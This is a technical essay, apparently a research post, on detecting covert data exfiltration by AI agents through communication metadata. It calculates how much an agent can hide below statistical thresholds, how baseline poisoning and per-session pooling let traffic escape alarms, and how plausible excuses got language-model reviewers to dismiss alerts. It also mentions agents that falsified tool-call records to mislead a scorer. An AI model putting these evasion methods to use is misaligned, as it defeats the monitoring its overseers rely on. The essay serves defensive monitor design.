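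The baseline still restricted the attack. Three of the original calls, including the one that starts another program, did not appear in any sequence that pH accepted, so an attacker would have had to give up the original attack's interactive session and use a change planned in advance. Wagner and Soto therefore advised defenders to keep the baseline as small and precise as possible. They also recommended monitoring the calls' arguments. Nearly all such detectors ignored arguments at the time, so they couldn't distinguish opening a harmless library from opening the password file.

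The evidence is limited to one attack on one program with one detector. Wagner and Soto checked the disguised attack's sequence against the learned baseline but never ran the attack.

The result also shows that hiding one feature can expose another. An agent that needed 135 tool calls to disguise eight would have a session more than five times as long as the median coding session in the TraceLab data. That length is still far below the 99th percentile, so a general coding agent could escape detection more easily than a weather worker.

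*The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in a study of tools that disguise the traffic of Tor, an anonymity network that some governments block. Two of them, SkypeMorph and StegoTorus, imitated Skype video calls. Both reproduced Skype's packet sizes and timings well enough to pass a test of traffic statistics, but SkypeMorph failed four of seven simple tests and StegoTorus failed six. Neither opened the control connection that accompanies every real Skype call.

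The paper lists 12 requirements for a convincing imitation, among them the right reactions to errors, typical user behaviour and even the bugs of a particular software version. The imitator has to meet all of them, while an observer needs to find only a few discrepancies. Adding a fake control connection wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers dropped a few packets from a real call, activity on the control connection rose immediately, whereas a connection carrying dummy data would not have reacted. (They reasoned about such improved imitations but didn't build them.)

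The two findings are compatible because the Skype imitators weren't running Skype, while Wagner and Soto's attacker had taken over a real program. An agent that misuses its own role is more like the hijacked program, because it runs on the usual platform, calls the usual tools and reacts to errors as it always does. Houmansadr and colleagues thought that running real Skype and hiding data inside its calls was more promising than imitating it.

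These tests are more useful against a script that imitates an agent, or an agent that imitates one with a different role. A monitor could delay a tool's reply or return a harmless error, then check whether the sender retries as a real agent would. It could also check patterns that always hold in honest traffic, such as a worker replying only after the planner sends a request.

### How much fits below the threshold

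An agent that stays inside the baseline can still send stolen data, and a monitor can calculate roughly how much. Suppose an agent's message sizes have a standard deviation of 500 bytes and the monitor tests the average size of 10,000 independent messages. The standard error of the average is

500 / √10,000 = 5 bytes

If the monitor raises an alarm at two standard errors above normal, the hidden excess must stay below 10 bytes a message, or 100,000 bytes in total. In general,

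largest hidden total = 2 × standard deviation × √(number of messages)

| Messages tested together | Time at 100 messages an hour | Largest excess per message | Largest hidden total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 hour | 100 bytes | 10,000 bytes |
| 10,000 | 4 days | 10 bytes | 100,000 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 14 months | 1 byte | 1,000,000 bytes |

An agent that sends 100 times as many messages can hide only ten times as much data. Stealing a 1 TB model this way would take a billion billion messages. But 100,000 bytes can hold more than 2,200 encryption keys of 44 characters each.

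An agent with a narrower baseline can hide less data. The weather worker's request sizes have a robust standard deviation of only 4.45 bytes, so it could hide about 890 bytes, or 20 keys, over 10,000 messages. This supports Wagner and Soto's advice about precision.

An agent at the 10-byte limit has a 50% chance of triggering the alarm, and one that adds 20 bytes to each message has a 98% chance. The test also flags about 2.3% of harmless agents, which is too many for an operator with hundreds of agents. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises the limit to about 15 bytes per message, but the limit on total added bytes still grows with the square root of the number of messages.

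### The square-root law

Steganography researchers have found the same relationship for messages hidden in images. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) explains that the amount someone can hide safely grows with the square root of the space available. If the payload grows faster than that, detection becomes almost certain with long enough observation, and if it grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guessing.

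Each message provides evidence in proportion to the square of its excess. Halving the excess cuts the evidence per message to a quarter, so the agent can send four times as many messages, and twice as much hidden data, for the same total evidence.

This also gives a limit for tests other than the average. If sizes follow a bell curve and the agent adds the same amount to every message, the relative entropy between its traffic and honest traffic, in natural logarithms, is

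ε = number of messages × (excess / standard deviation)² / 2

If an agent adds one byte to each of 10,000 messages, ε is 0.02. By the bound given earlier for collusion tests, no test of message sizes can then have a detection rate more than 10 percentage points above its false positive rate. To stay this hard to detect, the agent can hide only 10,000 bytes, a tenth of what it could hide from the two-standard-error test.

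*Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2019) provides the closest theory for metadata. In its model, a hidden sender adds packets to someone else's traffic, and a monitor sees only the times at which packets pass. If normal packets follow the Poisson model, the sender can safely add a number proportional to the square root of the number of normal packets. By the paper's formula, the sender can add about 14 packets to 10,000, or about 141 to a million, while keeping the monitor's detection rate within 10 percentage points of its false positive rate.

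This limit applies to the number of packets, not bytes. A monitor that checked only timing would miss 14 large files as easily as 14 short notes, so it also has to check sizes.

Soltani and colleagues extend the result from the Poisson model to other distributions of the gaps between packets, but they assume that both sides know the distribution and that the gaps are independent. The gaps in real agents' traffic aren't independent. Suppose tasks arrive as a Poisson process, with an average of 500 per monitoring period, and each produces exactly 20 messages. The total message count then has a standard deviation of about 450, instead of the 100 it would have if messages arrived independently, which gives an agent roughly 4.5 times as much room to hide extra messages in the total. But a monitor that counts messages per task would immediately detect a task with 21.

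*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proved the law for a source in which each element can depend on the one before, provided that the changes that hide the payload are independent of each other. Ker adds that sender and receiver must share a secret key whose length grows at least in proportion to the payload, which could be an obstacle for agents that have had no chance to agree on one.

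### When the limit doesn't hold

The square-root law applies to imperfect imitation. If an agent could reproduce the distribution of normal traffic exactly, its messages would be perfectly secure under Cachin's definition, and the amount it could hide would grow in proportion to the traffic. Filler and colleagues consider exact imitation unlikely for complex sources such as digital media, because neither side knows the true distribution.

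A language model can imitate normal traffic more closely in the text it writes than in the sizes and timing of its messages. Sizes and timing also depend on tools, servers and other users' requests, which the agent may not be able to observe.

The limit also fails if a payload replaces normal data instead of adding to it. Suppose a backup agent uploads 20 MB of stolen files in place of the real backup. The size, time and recipient are all normal. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a sender who can write the cover material can break the square-root law even when the monitor knows exactly what normal looks like. To catch the backup agent, the operator would have to check its work, for example by trying to restore a file.

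Timing has a similar exception. *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2016) shows that someone who can hold back and release existing packets can send a number of hidden bits proportional to the traffic. The sender first slows the stream slightly to build up a reserve, then releases packets with delays that encode a message but have the same distribution as those in ordinary traffic. The receiver needs a secret codebook to read it. The proof relies on Poisson traffic, which agents don't produce.

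Another exception arises when the baseline is uncertain, because the calculation for message sizes assumes that the monitor's baseline average is exact. An average estimated from 10,000 clean messages has a standard error of 5 bytes, however much traffic the monitor tests later. With a million new messages, the agent could then hide about 10 bytes in each, or 10 MB in total instead of 1 MB. Collecting more clean data reduces the error, but harmless drift of a few bytes in the average size has the same effect, and more data doesn't remove it.

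Traffic can also contain places where a hidden payload is hard to detect. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) simulates a sender who spreads a payload over 16 to 4,096 images and puts more of it into images that a detector barely reacts to. With the detector's error rate held at 20%, the payload grew roughly with the number of images to the power of 0.8, rather than with its square root. With 256 times as many images, the sender could hide about 84 times as much data, compared with 16 times under square-root growth. Agents with large, varied uploads may offer similar hiding places, though nobody appears to have measured this.

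*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns against treating the square-root law as universal and attributes the different results partly to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) describes the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect systems. For agents, it's probably best to treat the law as a rough estimate of what a particular test would miss, not as a guarantee that an agent can't send more.

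### Fixed sizes, batches and caps

An operator can reduce the number of traffic features the agent controls instead of trying to detect imitation. If the platform pads every message to one of four sizes, the agent can encode at most two bits in each message's size. The agent can still put stolen data in the text, and padding can make that data harder to notice. For example, padding the 114-byte weather request to 256 bytes leaves room for three 44-character keys. The platform should therefore log the original size and add the padding after the agent finishes writing.

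Batching does the same for timing, and a fixed release schedule closed the timing channel in Metere's tests. If the platform releases messages every ten seconds, each message waits about five seconds on average. This adds about two minutes to a median coding session of 25 tool calls, which is tolerable for an overnight job but annoying for someone waiting for an answer.

Small disturbances may be enough to disrupt a hidden channel. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found that if a channel has no secret key, the number of errors needed to disrupt it grows no faster than the square root of the length of the cover. Spreading a message over more traffic therefore makes it less robust. This could help against agents that are still trying to agree on a key, but the result doesn't cover agents that already share one.

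A cap, such as the bandwidth caps that protect model weights, limits the total an agent can send however normal the traffic looks. For the weather worker, the operator could limit the location to 60 characters. That would prevent the 3,000-byte file from being sent in a single request and still allow the 58-letter Welsh village, but a 44-character key would also fit. A test of the average complements the cap on each message by limiting how much an agent can add over thousands of messages.

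### Features the agent can't observe

An agent can keep a traffic feature within normal limits only if it can estimate those limits and control the feature. It is unclear how precisely current models can control the size and timing of their own traffic, although some agents in the OpenAI incident falsified tool-call records to mislead a scorer. A monitor can make imitation harder by using features the agent can't observe, such as the receiving service's records or the agent's share of all traffic in a given hour.

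In Dworetzky and Fridrich's simulations, keeping the detector secret helped the monitor in some cases but not in others. When the monitor used a neural network called SRNet and the sender planned with the same network, the hidden payload grew as the number of images to the power 0.79. When the sender planned with a different detector, the exponent fell to between 0.50 and 0.66, so 256 times as many images allowed 16 to 39 times as much payload instead of 80 times. But when the monitor used the weakest of the four detectors, the exponent stayed between 0.77 and 0.80 whichever detector the sender used. These figures are for a sender who spread the payload cautiously. For a sender who completely filled the least suspicious images, planning with the wrong detector reduced the payload's growth more, with exponents as low as 0.13.

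Secrecy may also be hard to maintain. Wagner and Soto assume that attackers will learn how a popular detector works and can approximate its baseline by studying similar machines. This is easier with agents because copies of the same model in the same role probably produce similar traffic, so an agent with access to its own logs could estimate much of the baseline. The operator should keep thresholds and monitoring code out of the agents' reach but assume some of this information will leak.

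### Testing many sessions together

An agent can exploit a monitor that tests each session separately. Suppose it sends 10,000 messages in 100 sessions of 100 messages each. With separate tests, the two-standard-error limit allows 100 extra bytes per message, or a million bytes in total. Testing all the sessions together reduces the total to 100,000 bytes. The same applies when 100 agents each carry part of a payload. The platform must assign the identifiers that link the sessions, because an agent could change a name that it chooses itself.

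Pooling can also hide a theft that happens all at once. If the agent adds 200 bytes to each message in one session and nothing in the other 99, the overall average rises by only 2 bytes, well below the alarm limit of 10. A test of that session alone would catch it 98% of the time. The monitor therefore needs both short and long windows, with higher thresholds to allow for the extra tests.

There may be no single best way to combine the evidence. Ker describes a game in which the sender chooses how to spread the payload and the monitor chooses how to pool the results. Neither has a fixed strategy that is always best, and in 2010 he listed finding good pooling methods as an open practical problem.

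### Shifting the baseline

All of these calculations assume a fixed baseline. Many monitors retrain regularly so that harmless drift doesn't set off alarms, and an agent can exploit this by feeding them slightly abnormal traffic. Security researchers call this poisoning.

Suppose an agent normally sends 500 KB an hour and the monitor compares each week's average with the previous week's, raising an alarm at an increase of more than 5%. The agent increases its traffic by 4% a week:

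| Week | Average per hour | Change from previous week | Change from original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 KB | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 541 KB | 4% | 8% |
| 18 | 1,013 KB | 4% | 103% |
| 52 | 3,843 KB | 4% | 669% |

The weekly comparison never raises an alarm, although the agent sends about 10 GB of extra data over the year. If the monitor had kept the original baseline, the same 5% rule would have caught the increase in the second week. The agent could still have avoided an alarm by staying 4% above normal all year, which would have let it send about 175 MB of extra data. Averaging the hourly volumes over several weeks would expose that too. If hourly volumes are independent and have a standard deviation of 100 KB, an extra 20 KB an hour is about five standard errors after four weeks.

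Robust statistics such as the median only partly protect a baseline from a compromised agent. If 40 agents share a baseline, one compromised agent can distort the average but hardly moves the median. When the baseline covers only that agent's own traffic and all its messages get larger, the median rises as fast as the average.

A frozen baseline produces false alarms when normal traffic changes for legitimate reasons. One compromise is to keep the frozen baseline alongside one that is updated regularly. The updated baseline catches sudden changes. When the gap between the two baselines grows, the operator looks for a cause, such as a new model, prompt or tool, and can freeze a new baseline after finding one. A gap with no known cause is a reason to investigate further.

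The new baseline is reliable only if the traffic used to build it is normal. In their experiments, Wagner and Soto retrained pH from scratch and made sure that it hadn't learned the attack as normal. An operator can't be as certain about a new agent, which might send unusually large messages during the collection period and so widen its baseline. The operator could detect this by comparing the new baseline, before adopting it, with that of the agent's previous version or of a different model doing the same tasks.

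## From a metadata alarm to reading the messages

When a metadata alarm has no obvious cause, someone usually has to read the messages to find out whether anything is wrong. In a two-stage monitor, a lightweight metadata test scores all traffic, and a slower reader, a language model or a person, opens only what the test flags.

### A million messages, a thousand read

Take the earlier example of 1,000,000 messages a day, 10 of them harmful, and suppose the metadata test flags 0.1% of the total. The reader then opens 1,000 messages. If 6 of the 10 harmful messages are among them, even a perfect reader can't find more than 6. In general,

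overall detection rate = metadata test's detection rate × reader's detection rate

where the reader's rate covers only the harmful messages it opens.

The threshold of the metadata test determines how much the reader opens. The table assumes a test with bell-shaped scores and an AUROC of 0.99, and a reader that recognises 90% of harmful messages and wrongly reports 1% of harmless ones:

| Share flagged | Messages opened | Harmful ones among them | Real alarms after reading | False alarms after reading |
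|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 100 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 10 | 9.0 | 10,000 |

Reading every message finds about four more harmful messages a day than reading 0.1% of them, but it exposes a thousand times as much text and produces a thousand times as many false alarms.

Because harmful messages are rare, the number of messages read depends almost entirely on how many harmless ones are flagged. *StepShield* (2026) tested a monitor whose simple text rules passed 25.8% of agents' steps to a language model. Raising the rate of rogue behaviour from 1% to 20% changed that share by less than two percentage points. At that rate, the reader would open 258,000 of the million messages, so a two-stage design doesn't by itself ensure that few messages are read.

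A reader that checks flagged messages can only remove alarms. In *SilentCall* (2026), a test of hidden backdoors in agents' tool calls, the smallest language model used as a reader dismissed two malicious calls that a simple classifier had flagged. As a result, the monitor caught slightly fewer of them with that model than without a reader.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws, gives an example of how much a second check can help. In the example, 5% of cases are real. The first check catches 90% of them but also flags 30% of the others, so only 14% of its alarms are real. A second check that confirms 85% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones raises that share to 57%. The gain disappears if the two checks always make the same mistakes, so the paper recommends stages that use different kinds of evidence. Checking metadata and then reading the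 messages fits that recommendation better than giving the same model two prompts.

### A measured pipeline on simulated logs

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured a longer pipeline on simulated logs of a large technology company. The logs covered staff, machines and services rather than AI agents, and contained more than communication metadata. Each day, 422,509 events produced 4,732 signals, which a program combined into 85 alerts for a language model. The paper puts the alerts at 0.02% of the events, but each alert came with up to 25 events, so the model may have read as much as 0.5% of them.

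In one test, 39 of 73 attacks produced an alert, which capped detection at 53%. When the model could dismiss any alert, it cut false alarms from about 33 a day to 3, but it also dismissed every alert for 12 to 17 of those 39 attacks.

In Canale's recommended version, high-risk alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can dismiss other alerts only when its stated confidence is high. In three simulations, this version detected 127 of 209 attacks, and the model's dismissals caused none of the misses. In three further simulations, they caused four. On attack types that Canale had written after tuning the rules, the pipeline detected only 14 of 81.

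An attacker can also write text that persuades the reader to dismiss an alarm. Phrases like "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but plausible excuses did, such as a note that the engineering team had authorised a debugger. Given up to eight attempts, an attacker got Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to dismiss 56% of the attacks it hadn't already dismissed. For Gemini 4, the figure was 17% within four attempts. It would be safer to keep dismissed alarms on record, in case the same agent triggers more.

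### Google's and Amazon's systems

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a commercial two-stage monitor, which was in private preview in September 2026. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan all sessions and flag unusual ones. A language model then examines those sessions, gives a verdict and explains it. Another step analyses individual tool calls and their arguments.

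*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists a shop's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool from a new starting point until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or openly breaks a rule. A catalogue of 50,000 items would take 500 calls, which a count of calls could flag. The language model could then consider whether the user had a legitimate reason to want everything.

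The system analyzes logs separately from the agents, so it doesn't slow them down, but it also can't hold back a message. It requires operators to log prompts and responses, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. Google lists this requirement under "Metadata capture", although prompts and responses are content. The design therefore limits what the language model reads, but the operator still has to store the content. Google doesn't specify which features the statistical models use, so they may process text too.

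Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes guidance for this purpose rather than a single product. *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* tells operators to record message rates between agents, how often workflows run, response times, and error rates for each pair of agents, and to compare these with baselines from normal operation. Operators should also map which agents communicate and raise an alert when the map departs from the documented boundaries. AWS uses "two-stage" to describe combining alarms on these measurements with alarms on scores for the quality of agents' work. In that combination, a metadata alarm doesn't determine which messages someone reads. However, AWS also asks operators to write down in advance how staff should investigate an alert and when to escalate it.

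Google claims its analysis can tell complex business logic from unauthorised action, and AWS claims baselines catch deviations before they spread. The pages making these claims give no measurements to support them. They don't report a detection rate, a false positive rate or the share of traffic that is passed to a reader. Canale's experiments used Google's Gemini models but not this Google product, so they can't provide those figures.

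### When the agents belong to different companies

Suppose one company's purchasing agent orders parts from another company's sales agent. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that when an agent delegates work across such a boundary, both companies need records that match, and no standard format is yet in wide use. They also have to decide who keeps the messages:

| Who keeps the text | Advantage | Problem |
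|---|---|---|
| each company keeps its own | no new copy of confidential text | a company can alter or lose text before anyone opens it |
| one company keeps everything | a single complete record | the other company has to trust a trading partner |
| an outside log keeper | neither company controls the record | another place from which text can leak |

As a compromise, each company can keep its own message text and send only the metadata and a hash of each message to an outside log keeper.

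The companies also need to agree on what an alarm allows the monitor to open. The smallest useful amount depends on the anomaly:

| Alarm | What to open |
|---|---|
| a weather request of 3,114 bytes | that request |
| 60 ordinary-looking requests in an hour | all 60, since one piece of a file shows little |
| six new pairs among 20 agents | the 18 messages between them |
| a slow rise in volume over months | a random sample from the period |

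They should settle this before the first alarm. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) similarly argues that the parties to an audit should fix the policy, the period, the records and the decision rule before anyone looks at the evidence. A language model could read the messages first and return only a verdict, so that people read only the ones it flags.

### Committing to a message when it leaves

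A company that keeps its own text could hand over a harmless substitute after an alarm. A hash commitment prevents this. When an agent sends a message, the platform draws a random 256-bit number r and calculates

commitment = hash(r followed by the message)

The company sends the commitment to the outside log keeper and keeps r and the text. After an alarm, the company hands over both, and the monitor repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed a single character, the result won't match the commitment. If the hash didn't include r, someone could guess a short message by hashing likely texts, as with the city names in the weather example. A commitment takes 32 bytes, so a million messages a day add only 32 MB.

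A matching hash doesn't prove that the agent sent the text that was hashed. A dishonest company could commit to a polite order and send something else. The recipient's platform can check for this on arrival, but it needs r. If the agent chose r, it could pass on a stolen 256-bit key as r, so the platform should choose it. If both companies are colluding, the recipient won't report a mismatch. A gateway that all the traffic must pass through can calculate the hash itself, as the mail gateway does for attachments in Zhao's worked example, but it then has to process the plain text.

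The agreement should also cover what happens if a company can't produce the text. Zhao would leave the verdict undecided and report the missing record as a separate fault. Routine deletion is compatible with commitments. In a design like the one in *aiAuthZ* (2026), operators can erase old contents while the hashes remain verifiable, but nobody can read a message that was erased before the alarm.

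### Logs outside the agent's reach

Many designs protect a log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so later changes break the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain that also used a secret key, and the chain detected all 500 attempts to alter, delete, reorder or forge entries.

Hash chains don't help if the entries are false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, studied the records written by harnesses, the software that runs a model and executes its tool calls. In 28 runs, they made one harness leave out or invent text as it wrote its log, and the hash chain verified every time. In all 16 agent frameworks they examined, the harness was the only writer of the record.

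Records can be incomplete without any deception. The coding harness SWE-agent rejects some replies, for instance when the model makes several tool calls at once, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing tool calls for this reason.

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a ledger outside the harness that records what passes between the harness and the model, along with the processes the harness starts. Comparing the ledger with the harness's own record detected 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Reading the harness's record alone was less reliable in a separate test, where one language model flagged 49% of altered copies and 5% of originals, and another flagged 85% and 42%, respectively.

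Zhao proves a related result. A rule that uses only records written by the audited party can never soundly confirm that every action followed the policy, because an action left out of those records doesn't change them. In Zhao's example, an agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four. The fourth could have come from a person using the agent's account, so the mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove misconduct.

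*The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a product from Redpanda, where they work, that records agents' interactions through infrastructure the agents can neither read nor write. This would make it harder for agents to falsify tool records, as some did at OpenAI. But it assumes that the platform's operator is honest, which a trading partner may not accept. Regularly sending the latest hash in the log's hash chain to an outside party partly addresses this, because the operator can then no longer rewrite the whole log unnoticed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses a blockchain for this but notes that a timestamping service or a public append-only log could also work.

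Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out, it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

### Is it better than reading everything?

The reasons for using two stages are cost and confidentiality. In Canale's tests, a language model took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per alert and cost $0.0008 to $0.009. If reading a message cost the same, reading a million messages a day would cost $800 to $9,000 daily, and reading only 1,000 of them would cost $0.80 to $9. The other 999,000 would stay unread, and the log would record the reason for reading each of the 1,000.

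But metadata can reveal confidential business even when nobody opens a message, as the fingerprinting experiments showed. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, recognised the type of task in real agent traffic six times as often as chance would. Contacts with a sanctions-screening agent, a payment agent and a contract reviewer could reveal that a cross-border deal is under way. In a live test, an adversary that used only metadata recognised tasks from their opening steps and nearly always acted before the tasks finished. The method failed on kinds of workflow that weren't in its training data.

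An outside log keeper would be well placed to do this. Some companies already see much of the traffic. Dangol found that Cloudflare, Amazon and Google stood in front of 75% of 1,424 publicly listed tool servers. Splitting the log among several keepers would limit what each could learn but make it harder to detect patterns that span their logs.

After an incident that the metadata test missed, an operator will be tempted to loosen the threshold and flag 1% of messages instead of 0.1%, and after another incident 10%. A daily limit on how many messages the monitor can open, and a rule that both companies must approve changes, would slow this down. The monitor could also log every message it opens, so that the other company can recalculate the score and check that the message passed the threshold. An agent that learned the threshold could stay below it, so the monitor might commit to the threshold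 with a hash and reveal it later. An agent could also use up the daily limit with odd but harmless messages, though separate limits for each agent would help.

Harms that look normal in the metadata never trigger a reading of the messages. In Canale's simulations, every pipeline that kept false alarms within the set limit missed thefts that were visible only as high volume in a single log. An added baseline for each user, database table and hour of the day, and one for each data transfer route, caught 29 of 39 such cases, but Canale added them after seeing that the pipelines had missed these thefts.

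Reading a random sample of messages can catch harmful ones that the metadata test misses. If 10 of a million daily messages are harmful, a sample of 1,000 a day will include one about every 100 days. Sampling works better against persistent behaviour. If an agent hides text in 1,000 of the million daily messages, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of them each day and a 99.9% chance over a week, though the reader still has to recognise the hidden text. Sampling is also the operator's only direct way to estimate how much the metadata test misses, but at one harmful message every 100 days, collecting even ten would take almost three years.
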